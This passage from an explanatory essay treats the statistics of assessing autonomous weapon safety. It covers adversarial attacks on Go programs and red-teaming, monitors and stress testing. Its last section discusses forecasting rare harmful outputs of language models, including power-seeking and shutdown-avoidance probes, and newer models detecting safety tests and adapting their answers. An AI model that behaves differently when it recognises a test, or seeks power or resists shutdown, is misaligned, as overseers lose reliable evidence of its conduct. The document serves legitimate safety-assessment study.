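The last section's figures for new software came from the same theorem, and they also apply to a new environment. With 99% confidence that City B is no worse than City A, a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in City A needs about 19 million more in City B. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million more. The battery needs about 240 clean wartime demands at 99% confidence and 2,200 at 80%. The fleet would meet 2,200 demands in a little over two weeks of crisis, but each would put a real aircraft at risk if the batteries were in automatic mode.

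More peacetime testing can't replace those wartime demands. If the assessor is 80% confident that war is no worse than peacetime, the theorem gives about 73% confidence in the battery's 1-in-1,000 claim on the first day of the war, which is almost the highest that peacetime tests alone can achieve. After 10,000 clean peacetime tests, that confidence would fall to about 56%, because such a long clean record fits a battery that is almost perfect in peacetime slightly better than one that only just meets its goal. Nothing the assessor has stated implies that the almost perfect battery would be safe in war.

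If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the worst-case conclusion is zero confidence, however long the peacetime record. For an assessor who is 90% confident that the battery meets its goal in peacetime (θ = 0.9), this happens when φ, the confidence that war is no worse, falls to 10%. The assessor then thinks it at least 90% likely that war is worse, and that 90% could include every case in which the battery meets its peacetime goal. Zero confidence means only that these two beliefs are compatible with the battery being too dangerous in war.

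A φ of 10% or less is quite plausible for a weapon that an enemy will study, since the weapons described earlier usually did worse when the enemy or the conditions changed. An assessor who defends a higher figure needs a reason. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes several, of which stress testing suits the battery best. In stress testing, testers present the most difficult classes more often than they will occur in real use, while keeping the mix within each class realistic. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the class rates, so giving the worst classes more weight makes the rate on the range at least as high as the rate in war.

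The argument fails if the testers are wrong about which classes are difficult. Patriot's designers would not have listed a battery that had been running for four days as a difficult case. The argument also fails if the enemy can select the worst examples within a class. Salako and colleagues suggest setting φ from how often similar arguments have proved wrong. The safety standard IEC 61508 is stricter and accepts experience from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too severe for most small changes. For a battery going to war, the standard's rule would mean disregarding the entire peacetime record.

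### Opponents who search for a weakness

An enemy may find a class of conditions that testers never thought of. The best measurements of how much harm this can do come from the board game Go, in which computers have beaten the best human players since 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat that one opponent rather than to play well.

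The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it loses to human amateurs and was trained with less than 14% as much computation as KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo to block their first attack, a new attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the patched version. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before every move, far more than it needs to beat any human. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several other leading Go programs.

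Tests against professional players would have put the failure rate of the Go program KataGo close to zero, and that estimate would have been accurate for those opponents. KataGo had trained mainly by playing itself, and neither it nor strong human players had any reason to create the strange positions in which it blunders. These positions were therefore almost absent from the test profile, but they made up nearly all of the operational profile once an attacker sought them out.

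KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own. For one, they took turns training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The table shows how often new attackers won.

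| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (another attacker) | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same program (another attacker) | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

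The defences made attacks harder, and so did letting KataGo examine more positions. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many. But every defended program lost often to some attacker, and training the attackers usually took a small fraction of the computation spent on the defender (6% for the attacker that won 91% of its games).

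Top players have described the same contrast this year. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's highest-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most people in the game had expected Shin to lose even with the head start. A month later the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people who exploit the known weakness can beat top programs even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke's remark fits the published experiments, though it isn't a measurement.

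These results show that a system's average performance does not limit how often it will fail against an opponent who can search for its weaknesses. They can't give a failure rate for an air-defence battery. A Go program should in some ways be easier to defend than a battery, since the rules allow only a limited set of moves and the program already plays far better than any human. It also doesn't have to play worse in ordinary games to resist an attack, whereas adjusting a battery to fire on fewer friendly aircraft will usually let more attackers through.

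### What a real enemy can do

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that few armed forces will have. They could show KataGo's network any position they liked, see its response, and practise against an opponent that never changed. One of them needed about 500 days of processing on a single graphics chip before it won 60% of its games at a fairly low setting. An enemy who can learn about the battery only by flying near it gets a few attempts a night and may lose an aircraft each time. They often won't know whether the computer made a mistake or an operator stopped the launch.

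In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined attacks that aim to hide objects from military AI. They found many of them infeasible in practice because the attacker would need to know too much about the system or would have no realistic way to deliver the attack. This is a good reason not to assume that every weakness demonstrated in a laboratory will appear in a war. But the finding concerns missed targets, and the battery's *q* concerns the opposite error. An enemy may have less interest in causing that error, since the surest benefit comes from getting an attacker past the battery. Still, if the battery shoots down a friendly fighter, the enemy benefits from the loss of the aircraft and also because the commander may then turn automatic mode off.

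A simpler attack may also work where a sophisticated one fails. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that many academic attacks may fail in real conditions, but finds that ordinary hacking is often easier for an attacker who can get into the computer system. Strong cyber defence is therefore the first protection against probably most attacks on military AI, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023).

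The worst case over all possible enemies is probably too pessimistic for most actual ones. How much too pessimistic depends on what an assessor can show about the enemy's access to the system. Access made a large difference for the Go program with the new type of network. It lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never played it before, and 78% to a version retrained against it, even though it examined far more positions per move against the retrained version. Good evidence that no enemy has captured a battery, copied its software or bought a similar export model would therefore justify a much milder assumption. It would not justify the peacetime bound of 1 in 1,000, because even the original attacker's 2.5% is 25 times as high.

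An assessor can also look for physical limits on the mix of aircraft. If the air force has so few fighters that damaged ones could never exceed a tenth of the battery's friendly tracks, even in the worst hour, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula implies that about 300 clean tests with damaged fighters, instead of 3,000, are enough to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The assessor would need figures on aircraft numbers, repair times and likely losses, which an air force can estimate much better than an enemy's ingenuity.

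Failed attacks by a red team are useful evidence if the team had at least as much access, time and skill as the enemy is likely to have, but they are hard to turn into a failure rate. The 3/*N* rule doesn't apply to 3,000 failed attempts by one team, because each attempt builds on the previous ones and they may all share the same blind spot. One of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained made no further progress against the nine-round defender and won only 4% of its games at the higher setting, a result that might have led testers to declare the defence a success. A different attacker won 42% of its games against the same program while the program was examining 16 times as many positions.

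### Why the estimate goes out of date

Even an accurate failure rate against a real enemy applies only to what that enemy knew at the time. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 version of KataGo, trained to resist the original attack, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original attacker. That is a loss rate of 5.9%, with a 95% upper bound of about 7%. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker, which won 47% of its games against the same version. KataGo was examining 4,096 positions per move in these games, whereas it had played the earlier ones without looking ahead. Excalibur's hit rate in Ukraine fell similarly once Russian forces adapted their jamming.

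The defender can recover too. Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any one fixed attack takes little computation compared with finding the attack. In their nine rounds of training, the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defenders. But in one test, retraining the attacker raised its win rate against the defended program from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence had. A failure rate measured just after a repair, against the attack that prompted it, is therefore likely to be the lowest of the whole contest.

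How fast an estimate goes out of date depends more on what the enemy has observed than on how much time has passed. A battery that fights every night may reveal a weakness within a week, while one that stays switched off for a year gives the enemy little to learn from. If the enemy captures a battery, the estimate could be obsolete in a day. An assessor should therefore record which enemy a failure rate applies to, which version of the software was running, and how much of it the enemy had seen.

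An assessor can rely on recent data instead, but that leaves fewer demands to count. Even with no errors, the fleet's 2,000 friendly and civil tracks from the last two weeks of a crisis support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 1 in 670. One week of tracks supports about 1 in 330. If the enemy changes tactics every night, only about 140 tracks are relevant, and the bound is about 1 in 50.

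## What can stand in for tests that cannot be run?

The Department of Defense recommends partial substitutes for realistic tests of autonomous systems, including simulation, adversarial testing, formal proof and run-time monitoring. Each replaces some of the missing tests with an assumption. For a weapon, the assessor also has to ask whether an enemy could make that assumption false.

### Simulating the dangerous cases more often

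If a simulator copied the normal mix of aircraft, nearly all its tracks would be easy ones and the battery would hardly ever make a mistake. Importance sampling gets round this by simulating dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then giving each one less weight in the total. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in real use and *g*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. After *n* simulated demands, the estimated failure rate is

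*q* ≈ (1/*n*) × [*I*(*x*₁)*f*(*x*₁)/*g*(*x*₁) + … + *I*(*x*ₙ)*f*(*x*ₙ)/*g*(*x*ₙ)]

where *I*(*x*) is 1 if the battery fires wrongly in situation *x* and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the battery wrongly fires only on damaged fighters, which make up 1 in 1,000 of its tracks, and it fires on 1 in 100 of those fighters. Its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 simulated tracks in the normal mix would probably include no wrong shots. If engineers make half of the 10,000 tracks damaged fighters, they can expect about 50 wrong shots. Each one gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, because the simulator produced damaged fighters 500 times too often. The 50 weighted shots add up to 0.1, and dividing that by 10,000 tracks gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

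The simulator can't supply the 0.001 in that calculation. If heavy fighting makes damaged fighters a tenth of the tracks, the weight rises to 1/5, and the same 50 wrong shots imply a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that the reference distribution required for classical importance sampling is rarely available in realistic testing of autonomous systems. For a war, as for live tests, engineers would do better to report a separate failure rate for each class of aircraft.

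Engineers also have to avoid simulating any situation too rarely, because a single failure in it would then get a very large weight and distort the whole estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) prevents this by drawing a fixed share of the runs from the normal mix. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10.

The leading demonstration comes from driverless cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the other cars in a simulator to drive normally most of the time but make dangerous moves at chosen moments, such as cutting in front of the car under test. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in about 1 in 310 tests, compared with 1 in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the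 experiment's precision. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. When they put a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks, 156 tests were enough on one and 117 on the other.

Feng and colleagues could calculate the weights because they had large records of how people normally drive. An air force has no comparable data on how aircraft will behave in its next war. Feng and colleagues also built the ordinary traffic from their driving records, so the agreement shows that the shortcut matches the long simulation, but not that either matches a real road. They varied only the traffic and the shape of the road, not the weather.

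### Checking the simulator against reality

A simulator that is easier than reality makes a system look safer than it is, and unrealistic flaws in a simulator cause false alarms. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the difference between simulated and real driving. Although 94% reported some kind of check, only 61 studies measured more than one kind of property, such as both the sensor signals and the car's behaviour. Even measuring several kinds of property doesn't establish which differences would change a test's result.

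Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose directly comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The data give only 83% confidence, so the engineers have to run more simulations or improve the simulator.

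This check works much less well for rare failures. If the battery's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, 500 live tracks have a 95% chance of including no wrong shots. A simulator in which the battery never fails would then appear to match reality, and so would one in which it fails ten times too often. Zhao and colleagues accept that small samples will usually contain no failures, and want separate evidence that the simulator's physical models are right and that its developers did careful work.

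Engineers can also use simulation to get more information from each live test. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the same situations live and in simulation, then uses many additional simulations to reduce the effect of chance on the live average. If live and simulated results have a correlation of ρ and simulations are plentiful, the number of live tests needed falls by a fraction ρ², or about 81% for a correlation of 0.9. But the method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues say that measuring the rarest outcomes is not their focus. If no live test produces a wrong shot, the live results have no variation to correlate with the simulated ones.

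### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way that a system could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A learning program controlled the random events in simulated encounters. It earned a reward when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and lost points for unlikely events, so it looked for near collisions that could plausibly happen.

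Separate studies estimated the failure rates of ACAS X by simulating large sets of encounters. In the largest set, 0.036% of about 75 million encounters ended in a near collision, 17% fewer than with the older system. In a smaller set of 100,000, the rate was 1.9%, about fifty times as high. Both figures are for the same version of ACAS X, so the difference came from the mix of encounters. Aviation engineers can at least base the mix on radar records of civil airspace.

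*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. A program can do the first two well without estimating a failure rate. Searches for failures also tend to converge on a single one, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). A search that found the battery's trouble with damaged fighters might keep producing variations on it and never find a second fault.

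Benchmarks that add up failures have a similar limitation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a ranking of self-driving programs, for combining failures in ordinary and critical situations without explaining how the number of tests of each kind relates to real driving. The same program could get a different score if the organisers added more difficult tests.

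Stress testing is more useful for comparing two versions of a system. One variant, differential stress testing, searches for situations in which the new version fails but the old one doesn't. That would suit the battery's frequent wartime updates.

Red teams add human ingenuity to the search, but their number of successful attacks depends on how long and hard they tried. Two teams that work separately can be used to roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The first team found a third of the weaknesses on the second team's list, so it may have found about a third of all weaknesses, which implies a total of about 60. Together the teams found 30, leaving about 30 undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The estimate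 is too low if some weaknesses are hard for everyone to find, and it doesn't show how often an enemy could exploit the remaining ones.

### Proofs and simple monitors

A formal proof can show that a program will never do a certain thing, for any input the mathematical model allows. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of an experimental version of ACAS X for drones, which used 45 small neural networks. For example, they proved that one network always advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Testing could not have covered every combination of position and speed.

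The proof applies only as far as the model matches reality. A proof about Patriot that treated time as an exact number would have missed the clock error. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) partly addresses this problem by bounding the difference between a simulator and the real system with a stated probability, but an enemy's new jammer could create conditions that the bound doesn't cover.

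Engineers might prove that the battery's computer never fires on a track that has answered the radio query correctly, but not that it never fires on an airliner. The computer receives only measurements, and an airliner can produce the same measurements as an enemy aircraft.

Engineers struggle to prove anything about large programs that learned their task from data, so they often add a run-time monitor, a simpler program that checks each decision and can block it. The battery's monitor could block every launch at a track that is inside the civil air route and has an airliner's height and speed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, describe separate guards for a system's environment, its health and its behaviour. A health guard that restarted Patriot's computer every eight hours would have prevented the failure at Dhahran, but someone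 would have had to think of that rule.

A simple monitor can also provide the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) argue that a monitor for a well-understood task might be simple enough for an assessor to believe, perhaps with 90% confidence, that it has no dangerous design faults. The probability of avoiding design failures would then stay above 90% however long the system ran. If the assessor knew only that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure would fall towards zero as the system faced more demands. They would not make this argument for cars on public roads, where dangerous situations are too complex, and a battery at war is probably more like those cars than like a factory crane. The argument is more convincing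 for a narrow rule such as the one about the air route.

An attacker who learns about that rule can exploit it by flying down the air route at an airliner's speed. The monitor also depends on the same radar as the main computer, so if the radar merges an airliner and an attacker into one track, both programs may be wrong.

The monitor's records have to distinguish actions it wrongly allowed from actions it wrongly blocked. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records combining the two kinds of mistake can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use the data conservatively.

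### Fault trees and near misses

A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards to the events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several rare events is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities. For the battery to shoot down an airliner in automatic mode, the computer must classify it as hostile and the operators must fail to stop the launch. If the computer makes this mistake with 1 airliner in 10,000 and the operators miss a fifth of its mistakes, the failure rate is 1 in 50,000 airliners.

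Testers can measure these steps more easily than the disaster itself, but they have to test the operators on cases where the computer is wrong. Operators who relied on the computer for most of their information, like the crew that shot down the Tornado, might miss 90% of its mistakes, which would raise the failure rate to about 1 in 11,000.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used a fault tree to estimate the risk of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles. They combined the rate of serious false alarms with the probability that leaders would respond to one by launching, and allowed for a higher risk during a crisis. Their central estimate was around 1% a year, with a 90% interval from about 0.02% to 7%.

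Several false alarms reached senior officers or leaders. In November 1979 data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused similar warnings. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin.

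The top of the interval is about 350 times the bottom, mainly because no false alarm has ever led to a launch. Four serious alarms without a launch are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of launch as high as 53% per alarm. That seems far too high, but choosing a lower figure requires judgement. Data on Russian false alarms are also scarce, and none of these four alarms happened during a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders might have been much more willing to believe them.

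For the battery, a near miss would be a launch at a friendly aircraft that an operator cancelled. Twenty cancellations in a month would provide far more data than a month without disasters, but they could mean that the computer is unreliable, the operators are very good, or both. The assessor would still need to know how many of the computer's mistakes the operators miss, which takes separate trials with staged errors.

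### Asking experts

Experts often have to supply the missing numbers, such as the share of damaged fighters in a future war or an operator's chance of stopping a wrong launch. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think expert judgement will remain important in assessing software because much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting such judgements. In Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer questions from their field to which the organisers know the answers. They give a range for each answer, usually one that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow and contained the truth about as often as they should. In other methods, experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates separately, to limit the most senior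 person's influence on the result.

People tend to be overconfident when they give very high or very low probabilities. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked volunteers general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of each answer. When volunteers gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that they were right, they were wrong between 12% and 19% of the time. The volunteers were not engineers assessing their own equipment, but engineers and managers can also disagree widely about rare failures. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

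Cooke's test questions could reveal that an expert is generally overconfident. They are much less useful for identifying who estimates rare events well, because checking the accuracy of 1-in-1,000 forecasts takes thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. An expert who correctly estimates how many radios will break in an exercise may still be badly wrong about an enemy's first attack.

Even a small doubt about an expert's claim can matter more than the failure rate in the claim. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the battery's *q* is below 1 in 10,000 but has no opinion about how high it could be otherwise. In the worst case that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider, there is a 1% chance that the battery always fails, so the probability of a wrong shot on the next demand is about 1 in 100. To justify a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expert would have to be more than 99.9% confident.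 Even a few tests without a failure would help a great deal, because they would rule out a battery that always fails.

### Fielding in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a driverless car's safety, but that this uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. Companies therefore often begin with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong.

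Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how much operation each stage can justify. The table applies their results to the fleet of 40 batteries. The assessor starts with some prior confidence that the battery and its monitor have no fault that could make them fire on a friendly or civil aircraft. The table shows how many clean demands the assessor then needs to be 95% confident that the fleet will get through a crisis week of 1,000 demands without a wrong shot.

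| Prior confidence that there is no such fault | Clean demands needed first |
|---|---|
| 92% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 |
| 7% | 25,000 |

A single wrong shot would disprove the belief that no such fault exists, and the assessor would need a different argument. Clean operation also justifies confidence for a shorter time if the fleet is growing. With 92% prior confidence, a year without a wrong shot by a fleet of constant size would justify 95% confidence in five more such years. If new batteries arrived at a steady rate from the beginning of that first year, the same confidence would cover only about 17 more months, because the fleet would handle more aircraft each month.

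The battery's owners could first run it with the launchers disconnected to learn how often the computer mislabels ordinary traffic. They could then switch to approval mode and insert some false tracks to see whether operators notice the computer's mistakes. Running one battery in automatic mode for several weeks at a remote site could reveal faults that take time to appear.

None of these stages includes a real attack. The figures in the table assume that future demands resemble past ones, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini warn against using a summer's operation to predict performance in winter. Peacetime and the first night of a war differ much more than summer and winter do. An enemy who knows a weakness also has good reason not to exploit it during the early stages, since a larger fleet with the same weakness would be a better target. A vulnerable battery would then have as few failures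 in calm operation as a safe one.

A government could treat the start of a war as a new first stage and put only a few batteries in automatic mode until it had some wartime data. This would limit the harm from a fault that all 40 batteries share. But those left in approval mode might react too slowly to stop the first attack, which may be the largest of the war.

### Combining the evidence

An assurance case for the battery would begin with a claim, such as that automatic mode is safe enough to use near the civil air route. The team making the case would divide this into narrower claims about the simulator, the monitor, the operators and the expected mix of aircraft, then give evidence for each. Bloomfield and colleagues also include "defeaters", which are explicit reasons to doubt a claim. One might be that the tests covered too few kinds of jamming. The team would have to answer it with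 new evidence or lower their confidence. They might also ask another team to write a counter-case arguing that the battery is unsafe.

This makes assumptions easier to find, but a weak one can still go unnoticed in a long argument. Suppose the safety claim depends on four narrower claims, and the assessor is 95% confident in each of three but only 30% confident in the fourth, that the enemy has not discovered a way to make the battery fire on friendly aircraft. The argument needs all four to be true, so the assessor can't be more than 30% confident in it. Hundreds of pages of good evidence about the other three would not change that, although they might make the whole case look stronger. Bloomfield and colleagues say that methods for calculating overall confidence are a research topic, and assessors often just judge whether the remaining doubts are significant.

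The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft was an assurance case that failed badly. Engineers completed it in 2005, and the next year a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The people responsible had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

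Even a thorough assessment can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Defeaters and independent reviewers reduce this danger, but only for doubts that someone thinks of. The battery's case should at least state its least certain claim on the first page. For a weapon about to enter its first war, that claim will usually be about what the enemy can do.

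## Are general-purpose AI models harder to assess?

The battery's computer does one job with a few kinds of measurement. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts almost any text and can produce almost any text in reply. If the manufacturer added such a model to the battery, the model would read the radar data, flight plans, radio transcripts and intelligence reports for each track, then label the aircraft hostile or not. It might do better than the old software with damaged fighters, because another pilot may have reported by radio that a damaged fighter is coming home. But in most respects, its failure rate would be harder to estimate.

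When a system reads free text, nobody can list every situation to test. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula requires knowing each class of track's share of the tests and of real use, but the same aircraft can come with thousands of different combinations of reports. The enemy may also write some of the text, for example by broadcasting a false distress call.

AI companies also release new models every few months, and each release can change behaviour on every task at once. An armed force could keep an old version, but it would miss any fixes. If it adopted the new one, an assessor might struggle to justify even 80% confidence that the update was at least as safe. At 80% confidence, the battery needed about 2,200 more tests without a failure.

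Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce the right label 9,999 times and the wrong one once. Passing a single test of a situation is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. But engineers can run the same input repeatedly and measure how often the wrong answer appears, which they can't do with a live aircraft. The battery's *q* is the probability of a wrong answer to each input, averaged over the operational profile.

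### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing. Most of them work at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Their method estimates how risky the worst query (an input to the model) will be when people send far more queries than the developers tested:

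1. Collect *m* test queries of the kind that users will send. For each one, measure *p*, the probability that the model gives a bad answer.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of test queries that score at least as high, and plot the logarithm of that share against the score. For one common family of distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of the largest values in a sample) predicts a nearly straight line.
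4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries in real use. Convert the score at that point back to a probability, which is the forecast for the worst query.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries produces a bad answer 1 time in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1 time in 10,000. Along a straight line of this kind, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Here it halves, so the number of zeros in the odds also halves, from eight to four. The forecast is then 1 in 100 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 10 for the worst of 100,000. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no bad answers.

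Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest.

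The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is much larger than these percentages suggest. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average difference between forecast and actual probability was below 0.02, so most of the large errors probably involved very small probabilities. Such errors would still be a problem for an assessor who needs to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

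The method also worked for queries that did not ask for anything harmful. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when none of the test instructions had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad action, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

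All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, but leave that problem to later research. Their method therefore predicts what happens when the number of demands grows, but not when an enemy changes the mix of demands. If the battery's model has read 1,000 honest pilot reports, its results on the ten riskiest are little help in predicting how it will handle a report that an enemy has written to deceive it.

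### Finding answers that almost never appear

Measuring *p* takes a lot of computation when *p* is very small. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which misses answers that express the same content in other words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the importance sampling described in the previous section to count any harmful answer.

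The researchers first made an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations, which made harmful answers more common. To correct for this, they weighted the copy's harmful answers, so an answer that the copy was 1,000 times as likely to produce as the original counted as a thousandth of a failure. The researchers can calculate these weights exactly because both models assign a probability to every word, whereas engineers have to guess the weights for damaged fighters in a future war.

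The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would most likely find no harmful answer among that many.

Repeated sampling also showed that a single answer can be misleading. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it chose words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. It also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until they had sampled about 1,000 answers per request, and less safe after that. A government choosing between two models for the battery could pick the wrong one if it tested each situation only a few times.

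Small changes in wording made an even bigger difference. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The battery's model might similarly be reliable with "pilot reports radio failure" and unreliable with "pilot says comms are out", and an enemy who could choose the wording would need only one version that made it fail.

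Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. This extends the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to realistic answers, but again both sets of requests came from the same source. The technique requires access to the model's internal workings, which an armed force buying a commercial model may not have. Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and it could have made mistakes. The experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering, but the battery's model would probably reason over a long series of reports.

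### Models that recognise tests

Both methods assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its newer models can often detect that they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data, or unrealistic responses from other software, can reveal the test. A model that detects a test may give the answers that evaluators expect.

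The effect on an upper confidence bound could be large. Suppose the battery's model never fires wrongly when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of them. Only the other tests provide evidence about war, so the 95% bound after *N* clean tests is about

3 / [(1 − *r*)*N*]

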